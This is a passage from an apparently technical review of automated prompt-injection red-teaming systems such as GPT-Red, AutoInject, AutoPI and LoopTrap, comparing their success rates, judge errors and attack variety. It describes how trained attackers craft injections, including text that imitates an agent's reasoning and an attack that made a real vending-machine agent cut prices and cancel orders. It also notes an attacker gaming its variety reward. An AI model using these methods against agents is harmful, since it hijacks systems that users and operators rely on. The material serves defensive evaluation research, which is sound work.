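$$R=\alpha\,r^{\text{sec}}+\beta\,r^{\text{util}}+\gamma\,r^{\text{pref}}$$

where *r*^sec records whether the attack succeeded, *r*^util whether the agent also finished the user's task, and *r*^pref is GPT-4o-mini's estimate. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part. An outside attacker usually can't observe whether the user's task succeeded, but a developer testing their own agent can.

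AutoInject trains a small 1.5-billion-parameter attacker from scratch for each combination of user task and attacker goal. Training stops when the target completes both, or after 260 runs of the target. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it succeeded in 21.9% of a small set of especially hard cases.

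With so many attempts per case, it matters how much the attacker learns and how much it gains from persistence. Chen and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks by removing the weight updates and the comparisons:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

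An untrained model with the same query limit did almost as well as the full system against the weaker target, but training doubled the success rate against the stronger one.

Persistence may also explain why GPT-5-nano completed more user tasks under AutoInject's attacks (90.2%) than without any attack (80.4%). An agent that gets up to 260 chances will sometimes finish a task it would fail on a single try. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the attacker learning to preserve the user's task. On the banking tasks, however, the version without weight updates or comparisons had the same completion rate as the full system, 87.5%, which suggests that repeated attempts explain most of the difference on this model.

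### Collapse onto one pattern

An attacker model that finds one successful attack may repeat it for every goal. RL-Hammer, for example, often left the attacker's instruction unchanged and put the same sentences before and after it. Wen and colleagues note that a tester could then reuse those sentences without the attacker model. In such cases, training produces only a fixed template suited to one target. Training again from a different random start can produce a different pattern, so the target may have weaknesses that the first pattern doesn't exploit.

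Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for variety, but it learned to exploit the measures of variety. It changed capitalization and rephrased the text when they measured overlap in wording, and added irrelevant questions when they measured similarity in meaning. The variety scores improved and at least 97% of attacks still succeeded, but the underlying attack was the same.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

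OpenAI saw similar collapses while developing GPT-Red. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker became better against its own defender but did worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse.

They wanted GPT-Red to have three properties:

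- Generality means that a tester can use it on new models, new kinds of agent and new test setups.
- Diversity means that it finds different kinds of attack, even for the same goal, so that a model trained on its attacks learns to resist more than one style.
- Validity means that it changes only what a real attacker could control.

To keep attacks valid, GPT-Red may alter only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it can rewrite a web page that the agent visits, but it cannot change how the search tool works. Programs and language models check every submission, and invalid attacks earn no reward.

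Wallace and colleagues built the training scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web browsing, email, coding and operating a computer from screenshots. One round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red writes a draft to a file, tests it on the defender, reads the result and edits the draft.
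3. GPT-Red submits a final attack, and the system checks its validity and inserts it into the defender's task.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
5. The algorithm updates both models.

In a smaller experiment with this method, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker used direct commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later found more complex strategies, including text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats it as its own. Later versions of the attacker were generally better against every version of the defender, so the attacker seems to have kept its older skills.

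To prevent collapse, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack. They argue that this makes the attacker look for each defender's particular weakness. As evidence, they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many worked less well. They conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect each defender and tailor its attacks. But some of this drop would occur without any tailoring, because attacks chosen for their success against one defender will usually do worse against others.

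The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say it used about as much compute as the whole reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published training run devoted to safety.

### Tests of GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the IPI Arena scenarios, which GPT-Red hadn't seen in training, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the results. Some of this lead comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of test queries, so its training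 helped too. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 also attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones.

The most realistic test was against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation of it. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system, though this simulation closely resembled the real agent.

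### The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model at the time. It had used attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors in training since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues then tested the new model in several ways:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in the IPI Arena scenarios, with test queries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
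| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 IPI Arena contest | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in datasets and areas left out of training | It resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | It resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The third test is the most demanding of the four because OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. The human attacks are less informative about future attackers because they are a fixed set from an earlier contest, and the people who wrote them could not adapt to the new model.

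The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6, because OpenAI trained it on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished training. In the IPI Arena test, GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its weights still reflected what had worked on older models. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often.

Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the comparison with GPT-5.1 also reflects every other improvement between the two models. A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence. They trained defenders against a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, or an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Training against the learning attacker produced the fastest gains and the defender most robust to direct injections it hadn't seen.

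Wallace and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 resisted attacks simply by refusing more requests, and found no loss of ordinary ability. Their results provide less evidence about jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks through images, because GPT-Red had less training on these.

### General targets and general goals

GPT-Red is meant to work on any target, while *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, NVIDIA, April 2026) aims for an attacker that can pursue any goal. The paper addresses a limitation of attackers trained with a content-safety classifier as the judge. These attackers learn to elicit whatever the classifier recognises, which may not include failures such as leaking data through a web link.

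The system starts from a goal written in plain language. A large model, Qwen3-235B, writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request and criteria for success. The attacker, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, uses the examples and disguises to write attacks, and a judge model applies the criteria to the target's replies. Adding a new goal therefore requires only a description of it, without building a detector for that goal.

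Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers, each against one of three open models, and tested them on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On the kinds of goal used in training, the attacker that did best in validation tests succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the same model before training. On new kinds of goal, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% before training. An attacker trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals, but it had done worse in validation, so 29.4% is the fairer estimate.

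The drop in success rate from 85% on familiar goals to 29.4% on new ones may come partly from a change of judge, since a language model scored the familiar goals and garak's detectors scored the new ones. On some new goals, the success rate was zero because Qwen3-235B had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer matched it. Padmakumar and colleagues found signs of overfitting, because success on some new goals peaked before training ended. Rewarding variety improved the attacker in some runs but led to collapse in others.

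The five attackers differ in what they need to relearn for a new target and in what they can discover during a test:

| Attacker | Training needed for a new target | What it learns about the target during the test |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | A new attacker | Nothing |
| PISmith | A new attacker | Nothing, as its ten attempts are independent |
| AutoInject | A new attacker for each case | The results of up to 260 attempts |
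| Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker | None intended, though each version trains against one target | Nothing |
| GPT-Red | None intended | How the target responds to each draft |

RL-Hammer and PISmith adapt only before the attack. AutoInject usually has no separate test stage, because it attacks each case by training on it. Chen and colleagues also reuse its finished texts on other targets, without further learning. Only GPT-Red combines general training with feedback from the target it is attacking, so it is the closest of the five to a system that profiles its target. But it doesn't produce a separate profile, so a developer has to infer the target's weaknesses from the attacks that worked.

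### What training costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that training an attacker by reinforcement learning typically takes around 10,000 queries to the target. Those queries can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5, compared with about $20 for the target queries in PIMiner's training. The $20 excludes the cost of running PIMiner's own models, because Wang and colleagues assume the user already has a subscription.

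The number of training queries varies widely. With its published settings, RL-Hammer generates 99,200 attacks in a full training run (310 goals, eight attacks per goal, 40 epochs). Chen and colleagues trained their own copy of RL-Hammer with 3,900 queries.

AutoInject is limited to 260 queries per case, and the full AgentDojo test has 949 cases. On GPT-5-nano, almost nine in ten attacks failed, so the total must have exceeded 200,000 queries. An attacker that needs 10,000 training queries but only one per case afterwards would use fewer queries overall once a tester had about 40 cases hard enough to use up AutoInject's limit.

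GPT-Red's training cost is spread over every target it attacks, but few organisations could afford to train such a model, and OpenAI keeps it for internal use. When outsiders test a commercial model, Wen and colleagues warn, the provider may notice the many hostile queries and ban the account before the attacker is fully trained.

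## Measuring success, effort and variety

Two attackers can have the same attack success rate even if one needed far more attempts and computing, or if one found many weaknesses while the other used a single trick throughout. The rate also depends on a judge's decisions about which attacks succeeded, and these are sometimes wrong.

### Repeated attempts

On Claude Sonnet 4.5 in IPI Arena, PIMiner's success rate rose only from 28.6% at the first attempt to 42.9% within ten, although each attempt builds on the last. The likeliest explanation is that the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. If a single attempt breaks scenario *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and attempts are independent, the expected rate is

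$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

If 6 of the 21 scenarios always break and the other 15 never do, the success rate stays at 28.6% however many attempts the attacker makes. If every scenario instead has a 28.6% chance of breaking on each attempt, the rate climbs to 97% with repeated attempts. PIMiner's result is much closer to the first case.

With only 21 scenarios, the rate is also imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for 9 successes runs from about 24% to 63%. Wang and colleagues report 61.9% for GPT-5.1, which is inside that range, so the four-scenario difference between the two models could be chance. The 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 is far below the range.

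A more serious error is to compare one method's success rate over many attempts with another's for a single attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published test in which a jailbreak method scored 89% against Llama 2 13B and the white-box method GCG scored 31%. The first method sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

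Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and similar settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies climbed steadily as the temperature rose. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker with 49 tries.

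They then sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study with about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that repetition can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent power. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to show that every new method beats plain resampling. The untrained version of AutoInject served as a similar check.

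### Errors by the judge

Every kind of judge, from a list of refusal phrases to a program that inspects the environment, can miss real successes and count failures as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per case, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

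Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the real successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% and miscounts 16%, which gives 46%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its scores can be compared across targets. A tester who has measured both error rates for each target can solve the equation for α, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each target.

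Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often marked as harmful. Judging errors can also favour one attack method over another. For example, some methods add strings of nonsense characters, which can lead the target to give confused replies that a judge wrongly marks as compliance.

Repeated attempts on a case make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, then 50 failed attempts will produce at least one false success about 64% of the time. An adaptive attacker makes this worse because it revises its text towards whatever the judge scores as successful, including failures the judge scores wrongly.

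Checking an agent's actions with a program avoids many of these errors, though a language model still has to judge some criteria. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests on IPI Arena, the open model Qwen3.6-35B was the target, wrote some of the attacks, simulated the tools' responses and scored the criteria that a program couldn't check, so a blind spot in that model could affect every part of the result. Google's ASPIRE counts a test as a success only if programmed checks confirm the harmful action and the agent's record links the action to the injected text. The link matters because ASPIRE also writes the user's request, which might prompt the action by itself.

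Badly chosen test cases can make a success rate misleading even when the judge is perfect. One jailbreak study reported success rates above 80% on "harmful" requests about political activities and treated this as a failure of the models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten such requests in the study, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

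### What counts as equal effort

Comparing attackers at the same number of attempts is fair only if their attempts take about the same amount of computing. Damianakis and Psounis measured the computing used by their own attacker, AutoPI, and three rivals, PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo has a language model rewrite injections and needs no training. They gave PIMiner and Climbing the Hill as much computing as AutoPI's full search used on AgentDojo, and counted training toward that budget. AutoDojo exceeded the budget.

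| Attacker | Training | GPU-seconds per attempt | Attempts allowed per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | None | 0.6 | 529 |
| Climbing the Hill | About 78 GPU-hours | 1.8 | 41 |
| AutoDojo | None | 2.9 | 104, at about three times the budget |
| PIMiner | About 2 GPU-hours | 14.4 | 32 |

PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, so PIMiner would have used over 20 times as much computing as AutoPI if both had made the same number of attempts.

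Giving attackers equal compute also biases the comparison, because it favours an attacker that uses little compute per query and queries often. AutoPI could run the target 529 times per scenario, while PIMiner could run it 32 times. Every query to a commercial model costs money and may alert the provider, so a tester might reasonably limit queries instead, which would favour the trained attackers. On the first attempt, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios and PIMiner in 31.9%, compared with 10.4% for the fixed template that AutoPI tries first.

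The training compute per attempt also depends on how much the tester uses the attacker afterwards. Damianakis and Psounis spread Climbing the Hill's 78 GPU-hours of training over about 99,000 attempts, which adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each. A tester who used the attacker only on IPI Arena's 41 scenarios, with 100 attempts per scenario, would add about 68 GPU-seconds to each attempt. The 78 hours is their estimate, based on running one of the three training stages.

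### Trying every technique

AutoPI, published in November 2026, aims to find many different ways to break a target. A profiling system such as LoopTrap concentrates on the strategies that seem to suit the target, whereas AutoPI works through an entire published list. The list comes from PIAtlas, a taxonomy in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) based on a simplified account of how a language model handles text. In this account, the model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, and each class of injection changes the part of the text that one decision depends on.

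| What the injection changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source of the text | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a reader or filter can make out the text | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| The situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | 3 | 18 |

For each scenario, AutoPI's full search has three stages:

1. It tries a fixed template.
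2. A generator model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, fitted to the user's task and the attacker's goal.
3. For each injection that failed, a model diagnoses the failure, and the generator writes up to three variants that keep the same sub-technique.

AutoPI's sweep makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. It tries the sub-techniques in the same order for every target and stops at the first success. AutoPI can also skip the sweep and use up to 600 attempts to rewrite the template.

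Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as the share of the taxonomy's techniques with which the attacker achieves at least one successful injection. They argue that a test should report it because an attacker needs only one working technique, so a test that omits the class of techniques a target is weakest against makes the target look more robust than it is. They cite Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular kind of spoofing. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't explore it enough.

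The target may be more vulnerable than its worst result against any single class suggests, because different classes can break different scenarios. If two classes each break 40% of the scenarios and never the same ones, the target withstands each class in 60% of scenarios but withstands both in only 20%. Leaving out a technique does not lower the overall success rate if other techniques already break the same scenarios.

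### AutoPI's results

The main test used all four AgentDojo suites with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoDojo doesn't support the hardest suite, workspace, so its success rate covers only the other three.

| Attacker | Techniques covered, of 34 | Success, all four suites | Success, three suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
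| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | Not tested | 62.2% |

AutoPI's full search covered 91% of the techniques, and no rival covered more than 65%. Climbing the Hill had almost twice AutoPI's success rate, but over 99% of its successful injections used an appeal to authority. The coverage figures come from longer runs that gave the rivals more attempts than the success-rate tests did, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their lower coverage.

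An attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank, with 22.9 techniques covered against 20.4. When they left out the scenarios that the fixed template breaks and compared samples of 132, the lead widened again, with 26.0 techniques against 20.8. AutoPI's extra variety therefore appears mainly in the scenarios where the template fails.

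That variety added little to the success rate on this target. Template rewriting alone broke 68.2% of the scenarios, and adding the full search's successes raised AutoPI's combined rate to only 70.6%. The full search was more informative about which kinds of injection a developer still has to defend against.

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full search succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in five each, and the fixed template alone in four. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than the other methods', a difference of one or two scenarios. AutoPI also had up to 529 attempts per scenario, while Climbing the Hill had 100 and AutoDojo had 30.

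Coverage on Haiku 5.5 is measured from the same few successes. AutoPI covered nine techniques, Climbing the Hill seven, PIMiner four and AutoDojo one. Five of AutoPI's nine come from the template it tries first, and the other four come from two further successes. These numbers are too small to show that AutoPI finds more variety against a robust model.

On IPI Arena, again with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios, Climbing the Hill broke 15 and AutoPI's full search broke 14. AutoPI broke two scenarios that neither of the others did, which is consistent with the argument for coverage. But in samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's injections combine about five techniques each, while AutoPI's use fewer than two. In small samples, attackers that put several techniques into one text therefore score higher on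 technique coverage.

### Counting vulnerabilities in ASPIRE

He et al. measure ASPIRE's variety in a different unit, the unique vulnerability, which is a combination of harmful consequence, injection method and entry point that produced at least one success. They divide successes by the number of tests ASPIRE ran rather than the number of cases in a fixed set, so its success rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's.

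One component of ASPIRE, the Explore expert, proposes tests in areas it hasn't tried, and another, the Exploit expert, repeats and extends tests that look promising. He and colleagues ran each alone on AgentDojo, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target:

| Version | Success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

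The Exploit expert had the higher success rate of the two but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It worked only from ideas that ASPIRE had produced before testing began.

The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis compare how many of ASPIRE's 96 vulnerabilities each defence removed, and He and colleagues report the success rates:

| Defence | ASPIRE's success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
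|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 84 |

MELON hardly changed the success rate but removed the most vulnerabilities. The success rate probably stayed high because ASPIRE chooses its own tests. When a defence blocks some attack routes, ASPIRE can use its remaining tests on the routes that are still open.

Both coverage and ASPIRE's count give full credit for a single success, so they don't show whether an attacker succeeds evenly across categories. For this, He and colleagues use normalised entropy:

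$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the discovered vulnerabilities in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. The score is 1 if all categories are equally common and 0 if all the vulnerabilities are in one category. ASPIRE scored 0.90 for the variety of consequences with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The scores for the variety of injection methods were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77, so the smaller model varied its methods but mostly reached the same few harmful results.

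### Repetitive attacks as training data

Developers often train models on the attacks that a red-teaming system finds. If those attacks are nearly all alike, the model may learn to resist only that kind of attack. RL-Hammer and early versions of GPT-Red both narrowed to a few attack patterns during their own training.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to resist a set of fixed attacks plus attacks generated by RL-Hammer, most of which resembled two AgentDojo templates. The success rate of a family of InjecAgent attacks left out of the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

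The rise doesn't isolate the effect of the repetitive attacks, because it is the difference between the model before and after all the training. It was also atypical, since the average success rate over the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. That average may be too favourable, however, because the five attacks that the paper lists as unseen include the two templates that RL-Hammer's attacks resembled.

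He, Wang and colleagues compared RL-Hammer with a version that earned an extra reward for strategies unlike those it had already used. They divided each training run into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on another unseen family. Attack success against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last with the ordinary reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with the extra reward. The trends support the case for variety, but the final difference is only five points, and the two runs started 30 points apart.

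Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a team from the same three universities later compared two whole collections of attacks. PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies with three unseen attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. The most effective of the three hijacked 19 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, but only 11 against the other copy.

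The larger collection gave the worse defence in three of the team's four set-ups. The team at least partly blames repetition, because both collections stopped adding many new techniques early on. But the attacks came from different systems and may have differed in other ways too. The comparison shows that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but the effect of variety is less certain.

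### Who draws the categories

Technique coverage depends on how the taxonomy divides techniques. If it splits one technique into five, an attacker that uses all five forms gets credit for five techniques instead of one. Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes, many of which sort attacks by the attacker's goal, how the text arrives, or how the attacker generated it. They hypothesize that their six classes are complete, but acknowledge that new attacks could refute this, and they plan to keep revising the list. Each added technique enlarges the denominator, so an attacker's coverage can fall even if its attacks haven't changed.

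The two of them also designed AutoPI and the taxonomy used to score it. To limit the advantage this gives AutoPI, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful injection three times without knowing which attacker wrote it, and they counted a label only if at least two of the three agreed. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, using two language models that convert texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Across all the AgentDojo scenarios, AutoPI's full search and PIMiner were about equally varied according to one model, and PIMiner was more varied according to the other. In the scenarios that the template doesn't break, AutoPI was more varied according to both. This check therefore supports AutoPI's lead in variety only where the template fails.

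The labels show which techniques appear in a successful text, but not which ones made it succeed. Injections from competing methods typically had five or six sub-technique labels, and some of those sub-techniques may have contributed nothing. AutoPI's shorter texts averaged about two labels, but 27% of the labelled successful texts from its sweep lacked the sub-technique that the generator was supposed to use.

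PIAtlas deliberately leaves out where the attacker places the text and what the attacker wants, while ASPIRE counts both. In one ASPIRE case, an agent followed an injection in the title of an empty Slack channel. PIAtlas would count the same wording in an email as the same technique, although a developer would have to protect a different input. A test could therefore cover all 34 PIAtlas techniques and still miss a vulnerable tool.

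Damianakis and Psounis haven't run AutoPI with another taxonomy or trained a model on its attacks, so it is unknown whether AutoPI's wider coverage would produce a more robust model than the narrower attacks of Climbing the Hill.

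## Target-specific attacks against templates: the measured difference

A large gap between a template and an adaptive attack, such as the one Nasr and colleagues found across 12 defences, doesn't show how much an attacker gains by knowing the target. Measuring that gain takes at least three attackers: one that sends a template, one that adapts without a profile, and one that adapts with a profile. If *S* is an attacker's success rate, the total gain splits into two parts:

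$$S_{\text{profile}}-S_{\text{template}}=\big(S_{\text{adaptive}}-S_{\text{template}}\big)+\big(S_{\text{profile}}-S_{\text{adaptive}}\big)$$

Xu and colleagues ran all three kinds of attacker in their tests of LoopTrap.

### LoopTrap and its baselines

The tests used the same eight models and 60 GAIA tasks as the study behind LoopTrap's profile. Each method had 20 episodes per task on each model, and an attack again counted as successful only if it at least doubled the agent's steps. Xu and colleagues repeated everything ten times and averaged the results.

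| Method | Success rate | Step amplification |
|---|---|---|
| A random template in each episode | 56.6% | 2.14× |
| All ten templates in rotation | 56.7% | 2.19× |
| GPT-4o, given only the task and a general instruction | 62.3% | 2.55× |
| The best template for each model | 71.7% | 2.61× |
| LoopTrap without the profile | 81.7% | 2.95× |
| Full LoopTrap | 86.3% | 3.57× |

LoopTrap beat the best template by 14.6 points with the profile and by 10.0 points without it, so the profile accounts for 4.6 points, or about a third of the gain. The profile accounts for a larger share of the gain in step amplification, where LoopTrap led by 0.96× with it and 0.34× without it. That difference of 0.62× is about two thirds of the lead. Amplification was also higher with the profile on all eight models. The profile may therefore do more to lengthen the agent's runs than to break additional tasks.

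The best-template baseline already uses much knowledge about the target. Xu and colleagues picked each model's template from their earlier study, which took 3,000 runs per model. They picked and scored the template on the same tasks, which slightly favours it. The 15.1-point gap between a random template and the best one therefore comes partly from knowing the target, without writing any new text. The comparison does not include one good template used on every model, which would show how much of the gap comes from avoiding generally weak templates.

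The 10 points credited to adaptation have several possible causes. LoopTrap's text refers to the subject of the task, while the static texts in the published examples don't, so part of the gain may come from fitting the attack to the task rather than to the target. LoopTrap could also make three attempts per episode, or up to 60 per task, with new text each time, while the best-template baseline repeated the same text. However, writing new text for the task isn't enough on its own, since GPT-4o without LoopTrap's strategies and memory scored below the best template.

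In separate tests, removing the skill library lowered LoopTrap's score by 7.9 points, removing reflection by 6.2, removing exploration by 6.1 and removing the profile by 4.6. The losses total 24.8 points, far more than LoopTrap's lead over the best template, so the parts' contributions must overlap. The test of reflection also cut each episode from three attempts to one, so some of the 6.2-point drop may come from having fewer attempts. Xu and colleagues didn't test the simplest use of a profile, which is to choose a template and send it unchanged.

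### Results for each model

The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Best template | LoopTrap without the profile | Full LoopTrap | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 75.8% | 75.2% | 86.7% | +11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 72.5% | 81.7% | +9.2 |
| Grok-4 | 88.3% | 82.5% | 90.0% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 90.3% | 96.7% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 94.0% | 98.3% | +4.3 |
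| Gemini-3-Pro | 62.0% | 86.2% | 88.3% | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 76.5% | 76.7% | +0.2 |
| GLM-5 | 51.7% | 77.0% | 71.8% | −5.2 |

Xu and colleagues write that LoopTrap achieved the best result on every agent by both measures. On GLM-5, however, it succeeded more often without the profile, by 5.2 points, which is more than the variation of about two points between repeated tests. On DeepSeek-R1 the profile made almost no difference to success. If the eight models were a random sample of all models, a 95% interval for the profile's average effect would run from about 0 to 9 points. The estimated average effect is similar in size to the 2.9 points that Red-Bandit's trained attackers gained from its choice of style.

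Few models match the average split between adaptation and profiling. On Gemini-3-Pro, LoopTrap beat the best template by 26.3 points, and adaptation without a profile supplied 24.2 of them. On Kimi-K2-Thinking and Grok-4, LoopTrap without the profile did worse than the best template, and only the full system beat it.

The developers argue that LoopTrap's advantage is greatest on agents whose profile shows one or two dominant weaknesses. As evidence, they say its lead over the best template is narrower on GPT-4o-mini than on Kimi-K2-Thinking. But the lead is wider on GPT-4o-mini, at 14.6 points compared with 10.9 on Kimi-K2-Thinking.

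Their argument better explains the profile's own contribution. The profile helped most on Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have the widest gap between their highest and lowest scores in the earlier study's profiles. GLM-5 and Gemini-3-Pro have the narrowest gap, and the profile hurt on one and helped little on the other. Across all eight models, the correlation between this gap and the effect of the profile is about 0.76. This is reasonable evidence that profiling helps more when a target has a distinctive weakness, but the sample is only eight models and the profiles' scores don't match their stated formula. LoopTrap itself used its own short eight-run profiles, which the developers published in full only for GPT-4o.

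The stronger argument for the profile is that it reduces the number of episodes needed. Without it, LoopTrap needed 1.7 more episodes on average to reach its first success on a task. Each episode runs the target at least once, so a profile that takes eight runs to build saves more runs than it uses after about five tasks.

### Baselines that don't add up

The result for rotating through the templates is hard to believe. Xu and colleagues say they count a task as broken once any episode has succeeded. The best template broke 71.7% of tasks in its first episode and never improved. Rotation tries all ten templates within ten episodes, so it should have broken at least 71.7% of tasks by then, but it had broken only about 57% after 20 episodes.

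Random choice has the same problem. Twenty random draws from ten templates include the best one about 88% of the time, so even if the other nine never worked, random choice should have broken about 63% of tasks, but its reported rate is 56.6%.

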